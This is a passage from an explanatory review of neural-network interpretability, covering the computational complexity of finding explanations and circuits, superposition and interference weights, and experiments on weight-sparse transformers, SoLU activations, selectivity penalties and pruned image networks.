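Accuracy figures show how much accuracy a readable design loses, but not how much easier the network is to explain or why ordinary training so often produces units that respond to several things. Two bodies of theory are relevant to these questions. Computational complexity theory describes how fast the work of finding an explanation grows with the size of a network. The theory of superposition is an attempt to explain when a network benefits from packing several features into the same units, and how this packing affects the connections between units.

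### How hard it is to find the shortest explanation

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer set questions about them. All inputs are yes-or-no features, and the output is also yes or no. Two of the questions are:

- Smallest change: how few input values must change to flip the output?
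- Smallest sufficient set: how few input values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are?

The simplest model they consider is a perceptron, a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a lender approves a loan when

4 × (has a job) + 3 × (repaid an earlier loan) + 2 × (owns a home) ≥ 6

An applicant for whom all three facts are true scores 9. Losing the job lowers the score to 5 and flips the decision, so changing one fact is enough. No single fact guarantees approval, but a job and a repaid loan give at least 7, so the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval has two members. The same method works for any perceptron: a computer ranks the inputs by how strongly each supports the current answer, then works down the list.

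A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, and tests each feature at most once along any path. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin. Finding the smallest change to the input is also easy for decision diagrams. The computer works backwards from the final answers, and at each test it compares the total change needed if the input's value is kept with the total needed if it is changed.

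The smallest sufficient set is hard to find even for a decision tree, and no model has a more traceable path. The values along an input's route always form a sufficient set, but a smaller one may exist. For example, a tree might test A, then test B on both branches, and output yes only when B is true. If A and B are both true, the route gives "A and B" as the explanation, even though B alone determines the output.

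The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues, including those for two further questions. "Easy" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set suffice? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
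| How many ways of filling in missing inputs give a yes? | #P-complete | Easy | #P-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems that require ruling out every exception, and #P is the counterpart for counting problems. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. To find a smallest sufficient set in a multilayer network, a computer has to search for a set and also check that no combination of the other inputs would change the answer.

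Multilayer networks are never easier to explain than the other two models in this table, which agrees with the common view. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports the same ranking for a different question, how many inputs could change without changing the answer. But the ranking of the two simpler models depends on the question. Counting exactly is as hard for a perceptron as for a deep network, although a close estimate is easy for the perceptron.

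### Why sparse weights don't remove the difficulty

The proof for the smallest change uses a problem called vertex cover. In a museum, for example, the problem would be to place the fewest guards at corridor junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. Finding that smallest number is NP-complete.

Barceló and colleagues turn this puzzle into a network. Each input records whether a junction has a guard. For every corridor, an OR checks its two ends, and an AND checks that every corridor passes. With no guards, the output is no. The smallest change that flips it to yes is therefore the smallest set of guards. ReLU units can do all the logic:

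NOT x: ReLU(1 − x)

x AND y: ReLU(x + y − 1)

x OR y: ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y))

Each OR has two inputs, and a tree of two-input ANDs can replace the large AND at the end. This gives a weight-sparse network in which no unit has more than two incoming connections. Barceló and colleagues add the missing connections with a weight of zero so that such networks fit the usual definition of a multilayer network. The museum's problem remains NP-complete when at most three corridors meet at any junction, so limiting outgoing connections as well doesn't remove the difficulty. A fast method for finding the smallest change in every weight-sparse network would quickly solve the museum's problem, and therefore every other NP-complete problem.

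Sparsity limits the difficulty if the network is also shallow. In the earlier example with three connections per unit and four steps from input to output, the output depends on at most 81 inputs, however many the network has. But 81 yes-or-no inputs have about 2.4 × 10²⁴ combinations, which is still far too many to check. The museum network can also be fairly shallow, since ten layers of two-input ANDs are enough to combine 1,000 corridors.

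### Finding circuits

Researchers who study the inside of a network usually want to know which units, as well as which inputs, produced an answer. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to decide whether a multilayer network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output when all other units are silent. The problem is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the circuit must match the network on every possible input.

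The problem remains hard even if the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes. The problem is also hard in shallow networks. Barceló and colleagues find that, under further assumptions, the smallest change is harder to find with 36 layers than with 6. This is consistent with shallow networks being hard too, because they were comparing degrees of difficulty among problems that are already hard.

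Adolfi and colleagues don't examine limits on the number of connections per unit, but the museum puzzle applies to that case, at least when units are either on or off. Each junction becomes a unit that is on, and each corridor becomes a unit that switches on if the unit at either end is on. Two-input ANDs combine the corridor units into one output. Silencing any corridor unit or AND switches off the output, so a working circuit needs them all. The smallest working circuit also keeps the fewest junction units that cover every corridor, so finding it means solving the puzzle.

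Loops make explanations harder to find in the worst case. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) shows that finding a smallest sufficient circuit in a network with loops is PSPACE-hard, even with at most six connections per unit. PSPACE contains all the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Even telling whether the output unit will ever switch on is PSPACE-hard in such a network, whereas in a network without loops one can find out by running it.

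Some useful questions are easy to answer, however. A computer can quickly find every unit that responds strongly to all the examples on one list and weakly to all those on another, because it only has to run the examples through the network. Checking a proposed label for a unit against known examples is therefore easy in both dense and sparse networks.

It is also easy to find a circuit that is sufficient for one input and has at least one part known to be essential. One way is to silence units one at a time until the output changes. The units active just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last unit silenced is essential to it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, because it may contain many other units that are unnecessary. They argue that a well-known automatic method, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, is suited to finding such circuits.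 That would explain why researchers sometimes get interesting circuits that contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

### What the worst case leaves open

These results show that no fast method works for every network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. But the proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles, and a network trained on text or photographs could be much easier to explain. Training has a similar gap between theory and practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a theorem by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only two hidden units can fit a given set of examples. People still train enormous networks successfully, because they don't need a method that finds perfect weights for every dataset.

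Solvers for logical formulas also handle many large NP-complete problems well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can translate the search for a circuit that works on a single input into a problem for these solvers, but that an efficient translation is unlikely for circuits that must work on every input. They accepted that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but thought the evidence available in 2025 was against it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is a more recent paper on automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

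Computing time is also only a stand-in for human understanding, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A computer might quickly find the smallest sufficient set for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, but that set might contain 4,000 of them, too many for a reader to take in. On the other hand, a reader may be satisfied with an explanation one input longer than necessary.

### Why packing pays when features are rare

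Complexity theory starts from a given network, while the theory of superposition offers a reason why training might produce one whose units are hard to read. The triangle described earlier is enough to show the advantage of superposition, because it stores three patterns in two units.

Suppose that each pattern occurs independently with probability p. If each unit stands for one pattern, the third pattern has no unit. The network misses it whenever it occurs, for an average squared error of p. The triangle's read-outs, worked out earlier, give a total squared error of 0 for a single pattern, 1/2 for two together and 3 for all three. The average error is therefore

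3p²(1 − p) × 1/2 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| How often each pattern occurs | Error with one pattern per unit | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.5 | 0.5625 |

Packing reduces the error about 66-fold for rare patterns, because two of them seldom occur together. Once each pattern occurs in more than about 46% of inputs, leaving one out is better. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of abrupt change between ways of storing features in their trained toy models.

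The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units, so larger spaces have room for far more features. But the small overlaps between these directions create noise, so a packed network works only if few features are active at a time. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n. In a residual stream of 256 numbers, each active feature therefore disturbs the read-out of any other by about 1/16, or 0.06. Some disturbances cancel out, so 25 active features produce noise of about 0.3, and 256 produce noise about as large as the signal.

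This arithmetic assumes that each feature is a direction and that moving further along it means more of the same feature. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample, a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks depending on the vector's length when added to the model's activations. If length can change what a direction means, the number of directions is a poor guide to the number of features.

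### Connections that nobody needs

Packing also affects the paths between features. In a transformer, one part influences another by writing to the residual stream. The strength of this link, called a virtual weight, depends on how much the direction one part writes overlaps with the direction the other reads. When thousands of parts share a few hundred coordinates, almost every pair overlaps a little and so appears connected.

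Some of these connections may be interference weights, which are useless or harmful side effects of packing. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in artificial models where they knew which connections belonged. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then looked for them in a transformer trained on English text and code.

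Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the layer's output using a few active features from a dictionary of 4,096. They then wrote out all the virtual weights among tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

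One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict a final E after the token IN. The output token with the largest virtual weight from IN is "utions", which never follows IN in the training data. Taken at face value, this weight would suggest that the model had learned an ending that doesn't exist.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities:

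effectiveness = 1/2 × average over the text of Varₚ(a)

Here, a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and Varₚ is their variance under the model's output probabilities p. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of a single token. If that token has a probability of 50%, the contribution is 1/2 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the token has a probability of 0.1%, the contribution is only about 0.002. A large weight therefore has little effect if the other paths have already made its target token very unlikely.

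A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss, its measure of prediction error, when the researchers delete that weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight was harmful. Helpfulness measures more directly whether a weight is useful, but it takes so much computing that Turner and colleagues estimated it for samples of weights.

The link from IN to "utions" was harmful, and roughly a thousand times less effective than the strongest links from IN. When Turner and colleagues ranked the links from IN by effectiveness, plausible upper-case endings came first, starting with T and then E. The size of a weight alone doesn't reliably show whether a link makes sense. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on sensible outputs, but a feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights on Arabic script.

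Deleting the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1%. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07 nats but still left about 50 million weights, compared with the 2.9 million parameters the model started with. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights helped on average. About 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total help, but that is still about 8 million weights.

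The example of IN and "utions" is good evidence that interference weights occur in trained language models. Both ends of the link are tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't be the cause. The example is weaker evidence that the model has no sparse description, because the transcoder had some polysemantic features, and Turner and colleagues suspect that better units, perhaps based on languages or parts of speech, would need fewer connections.

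### Linsefors's argument about MLP neurons

Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer packs features into the residual stream but not into its MLP neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity does not need to pack features. If she is right, MLP neurons might be readable as they are.

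She gives four reasons. Packing everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression. VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Deep networks have more need to pack features than the model of Turner and colleagues, in which 4,096 tokens and 1,024 neurons share 256 coordinates. In a model with 32 layers, each with four neurons for every coordinate of the stream, 128 neurons write to the stream per coordinate. The stream is therefore crowded even if each neuron represents exactly one feature.

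The noise argument is plausible but not conclusive. A neuron that stands for one feature can remove noise with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, interference of 0.3 has no effect, but the feature at full strength still activates the neuron. When several features share the neurons, no single threshold can remove noise from one feature without affecting others. Still, Elhage and colleagues showed that toy models can do at least some computation on packed features, and the triangle shows that the gain can be large when features are rare. Whether the gain is worth the noise probably depends on how rare the features are and how many layers the noise passes through.

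The component count is harder to judge because it depends on what VPD counts as a component. If the method misses rare features or merges related ones, the count will be too low, and rare features are the ones for which packing is most useful to a network.

Other work from late 2026 gives Linsefors some support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed units in InceptionV1, an image model that shaped much of the early research.

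However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have unreadable neurons without any superposition. Suppose two patterns have strengths a and b, and two units compute 2a + b and a + 2b. Both units respond to both patterns, so neither has a clean label. But there are as many units as patterns, and each pattern's strength can be recovered exactly. Doubling the first unit's value, subtracting the second's, and dividing the result by 3 gives a. So even if Linsefors is right about packing, the neurons could still be hard to read.

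### Predictions for sparse and dense networks

Complexity theory predicts that no fast method will always find the shortest explanation for either kind of network. Sparsity can still make a particular search much smaller. The sparse network in the earlier example has at most 39 hidden units on the paths to its output, which gives about 550 billion possible circuits. The dense one has 300 hidden units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible circuits. For both kinds, a circuit that works on chosen examples should be easier to find than one that works on every input, so success on those examples is weak evidence that the circuit works on other inputs.

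The theory of superposition predicts that weight-sparse networks will have cleaner units but need more of them. Packing uses extra connections because the network must collect each packed feature from several units. The triangle needs ten nonzero weights to store and read out three patterns, while three separate units need six. Training should therefore favour separate units when weights are scarce. With a fixed number of units, a sparse network should have to leave out some rare features and so perform worse than a dense one. Adding units should recover some of the loss.

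How easy a dense network is to explain depends a lot on where its features are packed. If the packing extends to the MLP neurons, labels for individual neurons will often be misleading, and so will paths drawn between them. If Linsefors is right and the neurons also have clean meanings, people could label them directly, but the paths between them would still pass through a residual stream crowded with features. A large virtual weight between two well-labelled neurons might do nothing useful, and researchers would have to test it on data to find out.

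## Training experiments that compare sparse and dense networks

Gao and colleagues tested these predictions by training small language models, some sparse and some dense, on the same data and comparing them. Other researchers have kept the weights dense and changed, for example, the activation function or the training objective to see whether the units become easier to interpret.

### Training with nearly all weights at zero

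Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to predict Python code written by larger models. After every training step, the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each weight matrix and sets the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, so the network's connections can change during training. Suppose the program keeps the two largest of three weights, which are currently 0.50, 0.30 and 0. If the next step changes them to 0.45, 0.05 and 0.10, the program keeps the first and third and sets the second to zero. The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.

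Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which Gao and colleagues call channels. Rotating the stream's coordinates can leave an ordinary transformer's behaviour unchanged, but in a weight-sparse model it would make most of the zero weights nonzero. The sparsity constraint therefore favours patterns that line up with individual channels, so a person can try to interpret the channels as well as the neurons.

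One part of the model stays dense on purpose. It is a table with an entry for every pair of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, and it adjusts the score of each possible next token using only the current token. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but each is easy to understand because it concerns one token following another. The table also stores common pairs, so the sparse weights don't have to.

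### Cutting a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In a third, the right choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

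To find the circuit for a task, they attach a switch to every node. A node here is a single number inside the model, such as the activation of one MLP neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it. A node that is on works normally. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training text, which is a form of ablation. The switches have the same positions for every prompt and every token. Gao and colleagues then look for the positions that minimise

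error on the task + c × number of nodes switched on

where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The model's own weights don't change.

Ordinary training works by making small adjustments, and a switch that is either on or off doesn't allow any. Each switch is therefore controlled by a number between −1 and 1 and is on when that number is positive. To work out which way to adjust the number, the training program treats the sudden jump at zero as a smooth curve. Although this is an approximation, it finds much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the task. The search is sensitive to its settings, so Gao and colleagues run it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

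Afterwards they keep just enough nodes to reach the set level of performance, and count the edges, or nonzero weights, between them. When they instead ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model, the model does very badly on the task. A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but gives evidence that the circuits compute something different from the full model.

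### Circuits about 16 times smaller

The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Pretraining loss is the average prediction error on text like the training data, so the sparse and dense models are about equally good at predicting Python.

An average loss can hide differences, such as one model being better at brackets and the other at strings. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the losses on individual tokens and found that the sparse and dense models had high losses on largely the same ones. The match was about as close as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. The models therefore probably have similar skills, although they could get the same answers by different methods.

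When the sparse and dense models are matched on loss, the sparse model has more units and needs far more compute to reach that loss. The experiment therefore compares explanations of equally capable models. If the models were matched on compute instead, the comparison would look quite different because the dense model would be much more capable.

Part of the 16-fold gap may come from the counting method, because the search removes nodes but not individual edges. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with three connections into each receiving node has at most 30. The count includes all 100 even if many are weak enough for a reader to ignore. A smaller count still helps someone who has to read the circuit.

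The experiments supported the prediction that sparse networks need extra units. At a fixed model size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but made the model's predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved this trade-off, so a wider model could be both more capable and easier to explain. Longer training helped less because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

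Gao and colleagues also measured simplicity by replacing each node in a circuit with a step function that could take only two values, then checking whether the circuit still did its task. If it does, a reader only has to explain when each node is on, not how strongly. Many circuits still worked, and adding units while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed tended to help, though the results were noisy. Adding nonzero weights at a fixed model size also tended to help, even though it makes circuits larger, so the sparsest network isn't necessarily the simplest in every respect.

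Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual weights rather than circuits, and ask whether a short rule can describe when a weight matters. They tested a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, a weight-sparse model trained on Python code by Gao and colleagues, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. Short rules worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the dense ones. This is useful evidence that sparse networks are easier to explain, because the test doesn't depend on prompts written for one task.

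### How one model closes a string

The clearest circuit is the one for quotation marks. In Python, a string that opens with a single quote has to close with a single quote, and the same goes for double quotes. The model therefore has to remember which mark opened the string. OpenAI describes a circuit that does this with two MLP neurons and part of one attention head:

1. The opening mark activates one residual channel if it is a single quote and a different channel if it is a double quote.
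2. In the first MLP layer, a detector neuron responds to either mark, and a classifier neuron tells the two apart. Each writes to a channel of its own.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector's channel as its key and the classifier's channel as its value. At the end of the string, it finds the opening mark and copies its type.
4. The copied type goes into a fifth channel, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

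To see how the head skips the words in between, suppose the match between query and key is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 50 other tokens. The softmax function then gives the opening mark a share of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 50), or about 98%, so the head copies almost only the classifier's value at that mark.

The steps above make up the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A channel counts as one node where a layer writes to it and as another where a later layer reads it. The stream carries the number between these two nodes without a weight, so the connection doesn't count as an edge.

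| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading in |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer reads the single-quote and double-quote channels | 2 | 0 |
| Detector and classifier neurons | 2 | 4 |
| The neurons write to their own channels | 2 | 2 |
| Attention head reads those channels | 2 | 0 |
| Query, key and value | 3 | 2 |
| Attention head writes the type of mark | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The query has no incoming edge because it is nearly constant. To check this, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value across ordinary training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats, more than five times as much. So treating the query as a constant is a fairly harmless simplification.

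The last channel also distinguishes quote types outside the task. In ordinary Python code, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it is unusually clean. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, although less so than in dense models.

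### A mistake predicted from a circuit

The bracket circuit is less tidy but led to a more interesting test. In Python, the last row of a nested list ends with two closing brackets instead of one, so the model must track how deeply the list is nested. An attention head in an early layer averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and writes the result to channel 1249. The channel's value has roughly three levels, for text outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list. A later attention layer uses this level to choose between one closing bracket and two.

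An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. If each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0, one bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1, so a threshold of 0.075 separates simple lists from nested ones. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two brackets also give 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a simple list.

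When Gao and colleagues made nested lists very long, the full model, with nothing removed, wrongly predicted a single closing bracket, and its mistakes tracked the level of channel 1249. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting a misleading comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may also average brackets, but the shared mistake doesn't prove it.

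This is better evidence of understanding than a count of edges, because the circuit helped people predict what the whole model would do on new inputs. However, Gao and colleagues had to tidy the description somewhat by hand. They removed the contribution of a second attention layer, which mostly amplifies what the first writes to channel 1249, and rescaled the first layer's contribution to compensate. On ordinary text, replacing the second layer's contribution with a simple function of the first's raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 nats when they set it to zero.

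### Connections outside the drawing

A circuit diagram shows only the connections that matter for the chosen task. The six channels in the main part of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram omits another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 more edges, for a total of 1,500.

The circuit that tracks the type of a variable has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a program creates a variable called "current" and sets it to an empty set. One attention head copies the name "current" to the token for the empty set. When the name appears again later, a second head finds the token that carries that name and copies the type from it. The two heads use seven channels for this, and those channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

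A researcher can use prompts for the task to find out which of these edges to ignore. Someone who started from a single channel with no task in mind would have to sort through all of them. Gao and colleagues say that either circuit would probably be hard to trace without data from the task. So even in a network with very few weights, the short path from input to output often applies to one kind of input, and a person has to choose that kind before finding the path.

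### Why the zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Most of a sparse model's weights are zero, but graphics processors can't easily skip them because they get their speed from multiplying large blocks of numbers at once. If the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, the processor must either multiply the zeros too or use slower circuits that can pick out single numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the block-multiplying circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the slower ones about 60 trillion.

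Training is also inefficient because part of the calculation stays dense. To decide which weights to keep, the program must calculate how every weight would change, including the zeros. Chips support a regular pattern of sparsity, with two zeros in every four weights, but it gives at most a twofold speed-up. Many neurons also end up dead and never contribute. Gao and colleagues think better software could recover some of the lost efficiency. However, they think scattered weights can never be as efficient as dense ones, because a chip needs extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

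Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way. Even at small sizes, they found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. When they announced the work, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method could handle things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that complex behaviour would have very large circuits, which people might need other AI systems to read. Some behaviour may also have no simple description.

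### Bridges to dense models

One way around the compute demands of sparse models would be to use one as a guide to a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers, and connected them with bridges. A bridge is a small learned mapping between the two models' residual streams at a given layer, with one half converting dense activations into sparse ones and the other half doing the reverse.

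Gao and colleagues trained the bridges so that translated activations match those of the receiving model. The sparse model should also make the same predictions as the dense model when it takes over at some layer, starting from the translated activations, and the same applies when the dense model takes over from the sparse one. With four layers there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose a model for each layer, but the training used only runs with a single change of model.

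They then used a bridge to edit the dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotes. They gave the model a string with double quotes and worked out how that channel would have to change to match its value for a single-quoted string. The bridge translated this change into the dense model's activations, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to a channel for lines that end in a colon also worked, but its effect was weaker.

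Both edits show that an interpretable feature in the sparse model has a functional counterpart in the dense one. Gao and colleagues call this result preliminary, and they chose both channels by hand. They had also trained the sparse model to match this particular dense model, so the edits provide little evidence about whether a sparse model trained on its own would learn the same features.

### Changing the activation function

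A cheaper idea is to leave the weights dense and discourage neurons from sharing features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers of a transformer with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of totals for all the neurons in a layer. The softmax shares go mostly to the largest totals. The effect is easiest to see with four neurons:

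- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (4, 0, 0, 0)
- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0)
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. Training should therefore tend to give features their own neurons.

On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their spread, so their overall size no longer matters. For example, (4, 0, 4, 0) and (0.04, 0, 0.04, 0) both become (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU models with up to about 50 billion parameters then had nearly the same loss as ordinary models, with a difference equivalent to at most about 5% in model size. Scores on other tests were mostly similar, although the SoLU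 models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

Three of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 pieces of text that activated it strongly. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

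The layer normalisation is another reason for doubt. The researchers judged activations before this step, but the rest of the network receives them after it, when small activations may have grown large again. One researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, its weaker activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many features survive in these weak activations, where they may be even harder to find than in an ordinary model.

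In any comparison at equal loss, a measure that covers only readable neurons can miss part of what a model has learned. A model that predicts as well as an ordinary one must still contain whatever it needs to do so, and if the readable neurons don't hold all of it, the rest is elsewhere in the model. A similar problem later made Elhage and colleagues more pessimistic about their own measure. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is less active.

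### Training for and against selective units

Researchers can also reward readable units directly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did so for image classifiers, using a score for how strongly a unit prefers one category:

selectivity = (highest − others) / (highest + others)

Here "highest" is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and "others" is its average activation for the remaining categories. A unit that averages 0.6 on dogs and 0.2 on everything else scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5, while a unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

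The researchers added the average selectivity score to the training objective, with a setting that could reward or penalise selectivity. In a network that sorts small photographs into 200 categories, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a second network, with ten categories, reducing selectivity about 20-fold lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy, and a large one reduced the first network's accuracy to about 25%.

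A network could have avoided the penalty but kept its selective signals by mixing them across units, like the two units that computed 2a + b and a + 2b in an earlier example. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted combination of units. That combination also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just mixed the selective signals across units.

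These results count against the idea that a good classifier needs units for single categories, but a unit can be readable without being selective for a category. A unit that detects vertical edges is easy to explain, yet it would respond about equally to most categories and have a selectivity score close to 0. The experiment shows how much accuracy is lost with one kind of readable unit, and only in image networks. The loss also depends on how designers encourage selectivity. Training for the filter-selection network of Li and colleagues, described earlier, rewarded different paths for different categories, and one version lost less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

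### Pruned image networks

Engineers usually make a network weight-sparse by pruning, which saves memory by removing weights the network can manage without. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked whether pruning also makes units easier to interpret. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from the image classifier ResNet-50. After each round, they reset the weights they had kept to their values from early in training and trained the network again.

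They judged the units by comparing them with pictures in which people had labelled every pixel. For each unit, they marked the regions where it was most active and measured the overlap with each labelled concept:

overlap score = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

A unit counted as interpretable if its score for at least one concept was above 0.05. This is a lenient test. If the unit marks 1,000 pixels and a car covers 1,000, an overlap of about 100 pixels is enough, because 100 / 1,900 is just over 0.05.

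Frankle and Bau pruned a network and counted the interpretable units among the 2,048 in its last layers. The count stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually fell along with accuracy. When 11% of the weights remained, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still represented the same concept. Frankle and Bau conclude that pruning neither harms nor improves interpretability until it starts to harm accuracy.

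This result may not contradict Gao and colleagues, because the experiments differ substantially. A unit with 2,048 inputs that loses 83% of them still has about 344 connections, too many for anyone to follow. Frankle and Bau also kept the number of units fixed, although, according to the theory, a sparse network needs extra ones. They measured whether units have labels but did not examine the paths between them. Pruning could simplify those paths even if the number of labelled units stays the same.

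*Concept-Monitor* (2023) found that pruning can increase the number of interpretable units. The experiment reset the weights to their random starting values after each round of pruning, yet some units responded to simple concepts such as colours before any retraining. Only the choice of which weights to delete could have caused this, so that choice must carry some of what the network learned.

### Mixture-of-experts models

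Mixture-of-experts models are activation-sparse on a larger scale, because a router picks only a few sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Companies use this design to save computing, so if it also helps people understand the model, it is the kind of sparsity that needs the least computing to provide that benefit.

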